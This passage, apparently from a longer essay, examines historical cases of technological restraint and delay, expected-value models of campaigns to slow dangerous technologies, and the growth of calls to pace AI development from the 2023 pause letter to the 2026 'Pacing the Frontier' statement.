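The spreadsheet by Matthijs Maas that Grace drew on is probably the longest list of such cases. Maas says it contains about 160 candidates. In some, one country or company decided alone, in others several coordinated, and in the rest outsiders imposed the restraint. He rated each case for how strong the restraint was and how well its lessons might transfer to advanced AI, ratings he calls subjective. He set out to find cases of delay and restraint, and added candidates before establishing why each technology had stalled. He calls the list preliminary and says many entries need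 much more investigation.

In his essay on Verfassungsblog, Maas gives six reasons why technologies have arrived late:

- Nobody noticed the opportunity. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733.
- Inventors and investors were unsure of the law. For centuries nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.
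- Local taste was against the technology, which is how he explains the decline of the early electric car.
- A government restricted it, as the Tokugawa regime did with guns.
- Officials fought among themselves. He blames this for delays to India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missiles.
- Earlier choices had drawn money and attention elsewhere. Research on neural networks may have lost decades because the available hardware favoured a rival approach to AI.

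Only the government restriction is clearly a technology control. The sawmill case comes close, since a rumour of a ban apparently deterred investors as effectively as a real ban would have. The other four cases show that technologies can stall for a long time, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone can make them stall on purpose.

Maas also lists technologies that people deliberately dropped. They include weapons, a planned Soviet computer network called OGAS that a government committee cancelled, and French hovertrains, which he says were dropped because of conflicts of interest among the country's elite.

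He is cautious about applying any of this to AI. Countries and companies have found it easier to give up a technology on their own when it needed long development with an uncertain payoff and no products to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these features are weaker or absent in AI, and that AI also lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible. He concludes that restraint deserves study as a backup strategy.

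### Attempts that nobody remembers

Maas thinks his list is too short. People remember frightening new weapons and broken treaties better than weapons that were planned but never built. Governments may also have considered technologies in secret and dropped them without leaving a public record. Even when a record survives, hindsight can make an abandoned weapon look unworkable. He adds that restraint has been more common than many people expected at the time.

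Unbuilt technologies are surely easy to miss, but people forget failed attempts at restraint too. Sandberg mentions numerous bills in the US Congress to outlaw phonographs, gramophones and video recorders, many backed by the music or film industry. They failed, or led only to taxes on recording media, and hardly anybody remembers them. A scientist who calls for a moratorium and persuades no one leaves even less of a record. Counting the forgotten cases would increase the number of known successes, but it could raise or lower the success rate.

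Many of the secret projects that left no record presumably ended because they didn't work. A longlist of restraint will tend to include failed projects like these, along with technologies replaced by better ones. For example, Maas lists Project West Ford, an American scheme to reflect radio signals off a belt of copper needles in orbit. The needles launched in 1963 worked. Astronomers objected to them, but communications satellites soon did the job better, so the United States had little reason to launch more.

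### Why the electric car lost

A dispute over one entry shows how hard it is to tell whether a technology was restrained or was just a poor product. In 1900 American carmakers built petrol, electric and steam cars, and only about a fifth of them ran on petrol. Ten years later petrol dominated. Maas attributes the change to taste, saying that buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and wanted them for touring.

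One reader of his essay found this deeply implausible and blamed the batteries instead. Lithium-ion batteries now store nearly four times as much energy per kilogram as they did in the early 1990s, and the batteries of 1900 were far worse. Another reader replied that the two explanations could not be separated. People thought of electric cars as feminine partly because they made shorter trips and needed no hand-cranking, and if buyers had cared more about exhaust fumes, more money might have gone into improving batteries. The first reader asked for numbers to support this explanation and didn't get any.

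A third explanation is the slow spread of electricity grids, which the economic historians Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) found had a key effect on manufacturers' choice of engine. Their estimates, in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, used a database of more than 36,000 American car models. In their Scientific American summary, *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, they say that electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not relative to their performance, and that by the 1910s they averaged about 90 miles on a charge. But manufacturers could sell them only where people had electricity, and most American households still had a poor supply or none in the early 1930s, long after the industry had settled on petrol.

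Taalbi and Nielsen also simulated a history in which the grids spread 15 or 20 years earlier. Electric cars came out ahead, especially in big cities, while petrol cars remained stronger in the countryside. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, puts the electric share at 68–79% if the grid had developed 20 years earlier.

Counterfactual simulations deserve some suspicion, but the sceptical reader was probably wrong to treat the electric car of 1910 as simply a worse car, and Maas seems to have left out the main cause. Whichever explanation is right, nobody was trying to hold electric cars back, so their decline is almost no evidence about whether a campaign can stop a technology, though it is good evidence against the idea that the best technology always wins. Checking this one entry also took a very large database, and Maas has about 159 others.

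### Lists chosen by their outcome

The technology writer Kevin Kelly, by contrast, concluded in *The Futility of Prohibition* that bans only postpone technologies. He looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the past 1,000 years, counting official injunctions by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture, and found about 40.

Kelly's chart of how long bans lasted leaves out those still in force, so it can only show temporary bans. Suppose ten bans begin in the same year. Four end after 5, 10, 15 and 20 years, and the other six are still in force after 50. The chart would show four bans with an average life of 12.5 years, although the other six have already lasted four times as long.

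He also found that bans have become shorter as technology has sped up. Leaving out bans that were still in force could produce this pattern by itself, because a ban that began twenty years before he drew the chart could appear on it only if it had lasted less than twenty years.

Maas and Kelly both list the Tokugawa restrictions on guns. Maas counts them as 250 years of restraint, while Kelly counts them as a ban that lasted a century and then ended, like the others on his list. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent debates about the future of AI are really philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change. The disagreement between Maas and Kelly fits that description quite well, but part of it is about how often controls fail and how long they last, which researchers could measure.

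AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has a stricter definition that would exclude both the electric car and the copper needles. It counts a case only if somebody had reason to expect substantial value from a technology and passed it up because of harms that would not fall directly on them. The project's researcher, Jeffrey Heninger, has investigated nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere), and human challenge trials (deliberately infecting volunteers to test a vaccine).

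The technologies in these cases are hard to dismiss as poor ones. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost, and that challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. The main doubt, as AI Impacts acknowledges, is whether any one person or organization stood to gain that much. A company that cooled the planet couldn't charge everyone who benefited, so the temptation may have been far smaller than the benefit. The project also finds its cases by brainstorming and asking people for examples of restraint, which leaves out the occasions when somebody gave in to the temptation. A better definition removes weak cases from the list but doesn't fix that omission.

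### What a success rate would require

One sound case of restraint would refute the claim that restraint is impossible, but estimating how often it works also requires counting the failures. In the invented table below, a historian who collects only successes would find 40 in world A and 40 in world B.

| | Controls that held | Controls that failed | All attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
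| World A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% |
| World B | 40 | 360 | 400 | 10% |
| World B, technologies few people wanted | 36 | 24 | 60 | 60% |
| World B, technologies many people wanted | 4 | 336 | 340 | 1% |

The last two rows divide world B's attempts by how much demand there was for the technology. A campaigner there trying to stop a popular technology should expect a success rate of about 1%, even though the overall rate is 10% and the historian lists 40 successes.

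Even the 60% figure could overstate the effect of controls. If 33 of the 60 unpopular technologies would have gone unbuilt without any control, the controls made a difference in only three cases. Tractability depends on that difference, because an altruist who funds a ban on something nobody was going to build achieves nothing.

To estimate how often attempts to restrain technology succeed, researchers could go through a century of parliamentary bills, treaty proposals and public appeals by scientists, and record every serious proposal to hold a technology back before looking up what became of it. For each proposal, they would note the conditions at the time, including whether the technology worked, who wanted it, how many groups could build it and what the alternatives were. Whoever makes these judgements shouldn't know the outcome, since it is easy to decide in hindsight that nobody really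 wanted a technology that was never built. Researchers would record controls still in force as unfinished, much as medical researchers treat patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They would also need to include similar technologies that nobody tried to control, for comparison.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a study of arms control, Vaynman and Volpe set rules for what to include and arrived at 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since about 1760, from airships to cyber weapons. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010, and kept technologies even if no agreement had ever limited them. They excluded supporting technologies such as semiconductors and railways, partly because nobody had seriously tried to limit them, so including them would have exaggerated the evidence for the paper's theory.

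Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to be hardest to reach when a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses look alike, because inspectors would have to look closely at things that states want to keep secret. In their dataset, almost no technologies of this kind had a successful agreement. But the dataset includes a weapon only if states have deployed it, so it leaves out Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, which was never built. A dataset about restraint would need equally strict rules for inclusion, but it would have to cover weapons that nobody built.

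### Sandberg's conditions

Until somebody builds such a dataset, the best guide is a set of patterns that Sandberg drew from well over a dozen attempts, including failures. He thinks bans can work when:

- the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious
- nobody wants it, or only a few people do
- there is a single point of decision and enforcement.

Attempts at restraint tend to fail when the technology is "lightweight", when the incentives to get it are strong, and when many regulators, developers or customers are involved. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) supports part of this, noting that arms control is harder to sustain when more actors can get the technology and when one side's cheating gives the others a reason to cheat.

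The table scores six cases. Sandberg used the first four to find his patterns, so they should fit fairly well. The last two are a better test because he didn't use them.

| Case | Visible infrastructure or obvious use | Few people want it | One body decides | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly | Partly | Nine states have them |
| Biological weapons | No | Partly | No | The Soviet Union cheated for some twenty years |
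| Human cloning | No | Yes | No | No known case in thirty years |
| Strong encryption | No | No | No | The United States dropped most export limits in 2000 |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | No | No | Partly | Scientists kept to it for about seven months |
| American nuclear power | Yes | Partly | No | Orders collapsed without a national ban |

Human cloning meets only one condition, low demand, yet restraint has held better there than anywhere else in the table. So the number of conditions met doesn't determine how well restraint holds, and low demand may be enough on its own. But a ban also achieves least when demand is low. Campaigners can sometimes lower demand themselves, as biologists did when they persuaded colleagues who had hoped to make mirror bacteria that the result could be catastrophic.

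The recombinant DNA moratorium should have failed by these criteria, since the experiments were cheap and scientists badly wanted to do them. Sandberg separately observes that bans affect research and commerce more than the technology itself, as happened with illegal drugs. This explains much of why the moratorium succeeded. Whether a ban works therefore depends on whom it has to stop as well as on the technology.

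American nuclear power is a more serious exception to Sandberg's conditions. Federal regulators, state governments, courts and local officials all had a say, and having so many of them made restraint easier. Sandberg's third condition seems to combine two situations with opposite effects. Having many decision-makers makes a dangerous technology harder to stop when each can build it alone, but easier to stop when each can veto it. Suppose five bodies each independently have an 80% chance of favouring a project. If all five must agree, the chance that it goes ahead is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the chance is 1 − 0.2^5, or more than 99.9%. Campaigners could therefore try to add vetoes as well as look for a single authority.

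Governments can also influence whether the conditions hold. Since 1952, American law has let the government order inventors to keep patent applications secret, and Sandberg says it has used such secrecy for a laser method of enriching uranium. That method might otherwise have made enrichment plants smaller and easier to hide. Secrecy orders seem to have reduced further invention even after the government lifted them. The best time to act is early, but Sandberg points out that the people a technology will affect are rarely aware of it then.

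### Delay, non-use and abandonment

History supports some kinds of restraint much better than others, and the evidence is strongest for delay within one country. Canada banned margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry wanted it to. Sandberg lists this among the less successful attempts, and the ban did fail to get rid of margarine, but it delayed it for decades. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* uses American nuclear power to show that heavy regulation can stop progress in one industry while the rest of society carries on. No American reactor ordered after 1978 was finished until 2023.

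A delay of this kind can prolong itself. According to AI Impacts, the cost of nuclear power at first fell by a constant fraction with each doubling of capacity, as costs do for most new technologies. From about 1970, builders had fewer chances to learn, so reactors stayed expensive and utilities had another reason not to order them.

There is less evidence of worldwide delay. One reader of Maas's essay noted that many of his cases involve only one or two countries, and that a delay in one place may not slow a technology much overall. Geoengineering is a partial exception, since climate scientists in many countries avoided even researching it. But according to AI Impacts, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

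States have a quite good record of non-use, which means leaving a weapon unused while keeping the ability to use it. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although thousands exist, and armies have mostly refrained from using lasers to blind people. Everyone would notice a nuclear attack at once, which makes non-use far easier to police than a ban on research. But every state with nuclear weapons has to keep choosing restraint in every crisis, and one lapse could be catastrophic.

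Permanent abandonment has the weakest support, partly because no finite record can establish it. Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a counterexample to their view that people cannot forgo a technology. They add that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation and would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They have a point about the timescale. Suppose the chance that somebody clones a human is the same every year. Even if it were 9.5% a year, there would be a 5% chance of thirty years without a clone, so the record can't confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, the chance of another fifty years without one would be below 1%. The record is also consistent with a risk close to zero.

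Destroying stocks, as the United States did with its chemical weapons, is better evidence that a government intends to give something up for good, because it makes a return slower and more expensive. But the knowledge remains, and a later government may want the weapons back.

### Technologies that could multiply output

None of these cases involves a technology that would make its owners many times richer. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) looked for precedents for regulating technologies that could raise economic output tenfold. They found very few, because people have developed few such technologies, if any. The closest they found were the farming methods of the Neolithic Revolution and the machines of the Industrial Revolution.

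Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting industrial machinery, but from the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and workers left anyway. The government repealed the restrictions in the 1840s, when most people regarded them as futile. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that Britain did not meaningfully slow the spread of its technology. They accept that regulation might delay AI's economic effects, but think it is unlikely to hold growth down for several decades.

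The British case is weaker evidence than it looks. Britain wanted to keep the machines for itself and was using them as fast as it could, so its rivals could see how useful they were. Nobody was asking those rivals to join in giving up something dangerous, and they had no reason to help with enforcement. The failure is strong evidence that one country is unlikely to keep a very profitable technology to itself, but much weaker evidence against an agreement among countries that all fear the same technology, which nobody has tried at this scale.

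The lack of precedent is still a problem for people who argue from past successes. Even if geoengineering is worth $10 trillion a year, that is less than a tenth of world output. A technology that raised output tenfold would add nine times current world output, roughly a hundred times the value of geoengineering. No one knows whether the taboos and funding rules that held back less valuable technologies would hold back one worth that much, and more examples of less valuable technologies wouldn't settle the question.

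## Whether unlikely, partial or temporary controls are worth funding

An attempt to hold back a very valuable technology can be worth funding even though it will probably fail. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, but companies still pay for the trials because the successes are worth so much. Comparisons of causes usually apply the same reasoning, judging a campaign by both its chance of success and how much good success would do. The expected benefit of a campaign to delay a technology depends on what people would do with the extra time and what might go wrong while they wait.

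### Step risk and state risk

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, distinguished two kinds of risk that delay affects differently. A state risk builds up for as long as a situation lasts. A soldier is more likely to be shot by a sniper the longer he keeps his head above the parapet. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid of a given size, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from making a transition and usually depends little on how long the transition takes; for example, running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

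Delay therefore adds to state risk, but it can reduce step risk if people use the time to learn where the dangers of a transition lie. Bostrom thought this trade-off was worthwhile in 2014. He considered an existential catastrophe within a decade very unlikely if technology stayed as it was, and thought ten more years of preparation might make later transitions much safer.

Some preparation for a dangerous technology depends more on time than on cleverness. Bostrom imagines a future weapon that would give every war after its invention a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If the weapon were delayed, countries might first learn to live together as peacefully as the members of the European Union, who had fought one another for centuries.

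In *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on the book, Kenzi Amodei disputes the claim that present state risk is low. The objection cites the Great Filter, the idea that something must stop most planets from producing civilisations visible across space, since astronomers have found none. If that obstacle is still ahead of us, waiting could be more dangerous than it looks. But it may be in the past, for instance at the origin of life, so the argument casts doubt on the claim without quantifying the risk.

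### What a delay is worth

The value of a campaign for delay, measured as a fall in the chance of catastrophe, is roughly

chance of success × (fall in step risk − state risk added while waiting)

Suppose a campaign has a 2% chance of winning a five-year delay. Preparation during those years would cut the step risk from 10% to 8%, but waiting would add a state risk of 0.1% a year. The delay would reduce total risk by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 percentage points, so the campaign's expected reduction is 2% of that, or 0.03 percentage points.

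If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, reducing its probability by 0.03 percentage points would save 2.4 million lives in expectation. A $30 million campaign would then cost $12.50 per life saved. If its chance of success were a hundred times lower, it would still cost only $1,250 per life, while the best health charities need several thousand dollars to save one.

However, an altruist who believes these numbers should compare the campaign with other ways of reducing the same danger. If $30 million spent on defences had an even chance of cutting the step risk from 10% to 9.9%, it would reduce the risk by an expected 0.05 percentage points, which is more than the campaign would. But the value of each kind of work depends partly on the other. The step risk falls during the delay only if somebody is preparing, and a bigger defence programme makes each year of delay more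 valuable.

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Campaign | Chance of success | Fall in step risk (points) | Added state risk (points) | Value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year delay, as above | 2% | 2.0 | 0.5 | +0.03 |
| Nobody uses the time to prepare | 2% | 0 | 0.5 | −0.01 |
| State risk is 1% a year | 2% | 2.0 | 5.0 | −0.06 |
| The technology would not reduce any existing risk | 2% | 2.0 | 0 | +0.04 |
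| One-year delay that is easier to win | 20% | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.06 |

Delay reduces risk overall if a year of preparation removes more risk than a year of waiting adds. A campaign's chance of success affects how much benefit or harm to expect from it, but not whether delay is beneficial or harmful. If delay would be harmful, improving the campaign's chances makes matters worse.

State risk counts against a delay only if the technology would have reduced it. Mirror bacteria would not deflect asteroids or prevent wars, so delaying them adds no state risk. Superintelligence might prevent other disasters, so delaying it could add state risk.

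For the same reason, delay can be harmful if it changes the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could protect people from dangerous nanotechnology, but not the reverse. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% step risk and nanotechnology 5%. If a safe superintelligence arrived first and removed the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk would be 10%, compared with 14.5% if nanotechnology arrived first. A delay that let nanotechnology arrive first would add 4.5 percentage points, more than twice what the preparation in the first example saves.

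The last row of the table shows why campaigners might prefer a modest aim. A one-year delay achieves a fifth as much as a five-year delay, but if it is ten times as likely, its expected value is twice as high. A partial control that stops nine groups in ten can also be very valuable if it makes the average wait for a disaster ten times longer.

How long to wait depends on how quickly the useful preparation runs out. In the first example, the step risk falls by about 4.4% of its current level each year. If it kept falling at that rate, waiting would be worthwhile for about 34 years. By then the step risk would be about 2.2%, and another year of preparation would remove no more risk than it added. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, used a similar model to ask when to deploy advanced AI, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble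 for humanity.

Nobody has measured how much danger a year of preparation removes. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses a model of an AI company to show how much depends on this number. Existing AI systems carry some state risk in the model, so slowing down increases the danger unless the company uses the time for safety research. The company has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to meet a limit on monthly danger, and it has to finish within 30 months so that a rival doesn't overtake it. It needs at least 17 months if it devotes all its computing power to safety research. If the research is half as productive as assumed, it needs at least 34 months and can't meet both limits. One policy that does meet both leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Gan based the inputs on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so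 the model is better evidence that research productivity matters than that delay would reduce the risk by this much.

### Doubts about such sums

Cremer and Kemp object that expected-value calculations work worst when nobody has good information about the probabilities, which is where existential risk researchers most often use them. They worry that putting a number on a personal hunch makes it look scientific. The first example is open to this criticism. Nobody could say with confidence whether the campaign's chance of success was 0.2%, 2% or 20%, and over that range the campaign's value goes from 0.003 to 0.3 percentage points. A ranking of causes could easily depend on which guess someone made.

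But someone who calls a campaign intractable is also guessing at its chances, without saying how low they are or what they are being compared with. Writing the calculation down at least shows which guesses matter. In this case, it shows that a critic should ask what people would do with five extra years before arguing about whether the chance of success is 1% or 3%.

Another problem is that expected-value reasoning can favor very small chances of success when the possible gains are very large. Cremer and Kemp quote a calculation by Bostrom that assumes a 1% chance that 10^54 people will exist in the future. On that assumption, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Cremer and Kemp compare this reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers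 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that a strict expected-value calculation favors handing over the wallet.

A campaign with a 2% chance of success is not much like the mugger's offer, because the danger is large and the calculation works even if it counts only people alive today. Still, the campaign has only about a 1 in 3,300 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and a donor who gives $10,000 of the $30 million adds about a 1 in 10 million chance. Someone who ignores chances that small would have to reject every donor's contribution while approving the whole campaign, which makes little sense. Cremer and Kemp suggest a threshold for how plausible a risk must be before researchers spend resources on it. That is more sensible, because dividing the cost among more donors doesn't change how plausible the risk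 is.

Enormous stakes also matter less than they seem when the choice is between two ways of reducing the same risk. The campaign reduces the risk by an expected 0.03 percentage points and the defences by 0.05, and multiplying both by 10^54 lives doesn't change which is better. The number of lives at stake matters most in comparisons between existential risk and an ordinary cause, such as malaria.

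### Campaigns that backfire

The calculations so far have assumed that a failed campaign costs only money. If failure also makes the catastrophe more likely, the added risk, multiplied by the chance of failing, must be subtracted from the expected benefit. This is the best argument for taking a low chance of success seriously, because even a small increase in risk can outweigh the benefit of a campaign that will probably fail. In the first example, where the chance of failure is 98%, the whole benefit would disappear if failure raised the step risk from 10% to just over 10.03%. With a 30% chance of success, failure could raise the step risk by more than 0.6 percentage points and the campaign would still break even.

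In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause in AI, or a push for one, could go wrong. Several involve using up political goodwill. If calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows, later warnings may carry less weight. AI companies might respond to the campaign by uniting against it, playing down the danger and sidelining safety researchers. Even a successful pause could do similar damage if it came too early, because people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed it.

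Other items on the list would make the danger worse. The work might move to less scrupulous developers, or into military programmes if the rules exempted national security. There might also be a rush when the pause ends, as Shah worries. Suppose a rush raised the step risk to 11% instead of preparation reducing it to 8%. Winning the five-year delay would then make a catastrophe 1.5 percentage points more likely, an increase as large as the original reduction.

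Bostrom calls these possibilities "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so the list can't show that campaigns do more harm than good. He also mentions that a failed campaign could help, for example by making governments or companies more willing to fund safety work as an alternative to a pause. If that happened often enough, a campaign could be worth funding even with no chance of winning.

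Campaigners can also make backfiring less likely. For example, they lose less credibility if they describe a danger without predicting a disaster by a particular date. Bostrom thinks a pause would improve safety most if it came late in development, because researchers learn fastest once they can test the actual system. He considers a voluntary pause by a leading developer, which would use up some of its lead, less dangerous than a government ban, partly because the voluntary pause ends when a competitor catches up. But it may be very short, since he estimates that current leads are a few months.

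### "Cannot be stopped" and "should not be stopped"

Some opponents of controls would oppose them even if they worked perfectly. Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002), in a passage that Cremer and Kemp quote, that failing to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster. He said this followed from his definition of existential risk, which covers lost potential as well as extinction. Someone who thinks the best future need not be highly technological can reject that definition. Even someone who accepts it can support a ban on mirror bacteria or a ten-year delay to superintelligence, since neither would end technological civilisation.

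Bostrom also calculated in 2003 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying advanced technology by more than ten million years. He argued that with each year of delay, vast numbers of people who could have had good lives never exist. But because the universe will remain usable for billions of years, even a long delay would lose far less than an existential catastrophe.

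The answer changes if only people already alive count. Bostrom took that view in 2026, pointing out that about 170,000 people die every day. He assumed that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would stop ageing and extend this to 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%.

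On these assumptions, about 2.5% of the people alive today would die each year, so a five-year delay would deprive about 12% of them of their chance of a much longer life. If preparation cut the step risk from 10% to 8%, as in the first example, the delay would not be worthwhile. It would be worthwhile if the step risk began at 80% and fell in the same proportion, to 64%. Binder similarly found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger risks than humanity as a whole should.

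Bostrom's conclusions in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* drew strong criticism. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expected people to quote it as a general argument for speed, although Bostrom says there that he isn't arguing for any particular policy. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the paper's moral stance all things considered, but thought it could be one part of a more plausible view. The argument applies only to technologies that could save a large share of the people now alive, so it doesn't support experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

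Protection from natural disasters is another common reason for wanting technology, since only an advanced civilisation could deflect a large asteroid. But Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate from Ord's *The Precipice* that natural hazards have at most about a 0.05% chance of causing human extinction in a century. At that rate, a five-year delay would add 0.0025 percentage points of risk. The state risk of 0.1% a year in the first example is 200 times as high, so nearly all of it would have to come from human activities, such as nuclear war. The estimate assumes that modern humans are no more vulnerable than their Stone Age ancestors, which may be wrong. Even so, natural risk is a very weak reason to oppose a delay of a few years or decades, though it is a good reason not to give up technology forever.

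David Manheim's *Safe Stasis Fallacy* makes the most practical argument against standing still. Following the writer Lewis Anslow, Manheim warns against assuming that society will stay the same if its technology does. One of his examples is the shift from nuclear power to coal. He also expects existing AI systems to keep spreading disinformation and replacing workers even if nobody builds better ones. State risk can therefore rise during a delay, and an estimate based on today's dangers may be too low. Manheim describes a choice between two sets of risks, and does not think that standing still is always worse. He says that people who agree about both sets can still disagree about whether to speed up, change the order of technologies or stop.

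### Whether one claim stands in for the other

Cremer and Kemp find it unclear whether the technological determinism they criticise is "descriptive or prescriptive". People might honestly believe that nobody can control technology, or they might say so because they don't want anyone to try. Evidence about successful treaties could change the mind of someone who thinks controls are impossible, but not of someone who thinks they are harmful.

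Bostrom's work doesn't fit the suspicion of a hidden preference for speed very well. In *Superintelligence* he rejected the argument that controls are futile and gave several reasons why a later arrival of superintelligence might be safer. When he argued for speed in 2026, his stated reason was that delay causes deaths. He also warned that a temporary pause might harden into a permanent ban, which would be an odd fear if controls could not work. Balwit's statement that many longtermists would probably slow technology down if they could is also evidence against a hidden preference for speed, although it is easy to say this about a choice one doesn't expect to face.

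Kurzweil fits the suspicion better, since he called dangerous technologies unstoppable but also objected to the harm that stopping them would do. Barnett and colleagues may fit it too, since Mechanize, which published their essay, hopes to profit from automation. Companies that lobby hard against a rule presumably expect it to have some effect, though they may only fear the cost of complying with a rule that doesn't work.

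None of this shows that the feasibility claim is false, because a person with a motive can still be right. People who dread a technology also have a motive, and may overestimate the chance of stopping it. A fairer test would be to ask the same people about many technologies, some they like and some they don't, with separate questions about how likely a particular control is to work and whether they want it to. If their estimates followed their preferences even for technologies with similar costs, numbers of developers and commercial value, Cremer and Kemp's suspicion would have good support.

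## Whether AI development can be slowed

When Grace wrote her first essay in 2022, she found that people who feared extinction from AI had hardly thought about slowing its development. By September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for a slower pace. The obstacles to slowing down have changed much more slowly than opinion, and some are growing.

### From the 2023 pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

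In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Elon Musk, who started an AI company the same year. No major laboratory agreed to pause. But Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) estimated from a survey of 2,444 adults that 51% of Americans would support a temporary pause on AI research.

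In *Am I taking crazy pills?*, kyriacos (August 2023) asked other members of the Effective Altruism Forum why they weren't pushing for an indefinite pause in AI development. Larks, another user, replied that being willing to press a magic button that paused AI everywhere was very different from thinking that campaigning was the best use of one's time. This is the most defensible form of the tractability objection, since Larks conceded that a pause would be good and compared the campaign with other work.

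Another commenter thought a partly successful slowdown would probably do harm. If it covered only some countries, ended early or held back only the leading laboratories, less careful developers would catch up and an overhang like the one Shah described would develop. A defender of the pause replied that this was demanding a perfect strategy or none, and that an early success could grow. The commenter was more hopeful about monitoring computing power and overseeing large training runs, which are also technology controls.

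The forum held a debate week on the subject that September. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed with David Manheim that the world needed a pause on large training runs, established by agreement among many countries and companies. Nora Belrose argued that a pause would backfire, partly because researchers learn how to make AI safe by working with advanced systems. Some people would have chosen a worldwide pause but were unsure about one that only some developers would observe.

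By August 2025 slowing AI was a respectable position on the forum, though far from a consensus. In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, about 26% of voters seemed to think it wrong to invest in AI, 15% to pay for it and 7% to use it at all. Voters were self-selected, so the results are only a rough guide to the movement. One voter weakly favoured moderate regulation, thought effective altruists much overstated the risk of extinction, and could imagine many ways for regulation to backfire, but was sympathetic to a pause if AI caused mass unemployment or a major disaster.

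Campaigners outside the movement were asking for more. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on a statement, backed by Bengio, Richard Branson and Prince Harry, that called for a halt to the pursuit of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. These conditions make the halt a moratorium, although nobody specified who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

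The biggest change came from inside the companies. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SmarterX gives its one request, which is for the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include:

- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic
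- Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI
- Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence
- Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind
- Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory.

A copy of the list saved on the first day in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 a few days later. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI helped shape its wording.

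The signatories asked for much less than the campaigners of 2023. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they want the tools needed to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary", but they did not ask anyone to stop. A sceptic can fairly say that this request requires no sacrifice from the companies and that the signatories went on building. An advocate can answer that the signatories were consistent. They acknowledged that no laboratory was in a position to slow down alone, so they asked for the one thing that would let the laboratories slow down together.

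In September Amodei published an essay urging slower AI development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on all the leading laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for Washington. President Trump, however, called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

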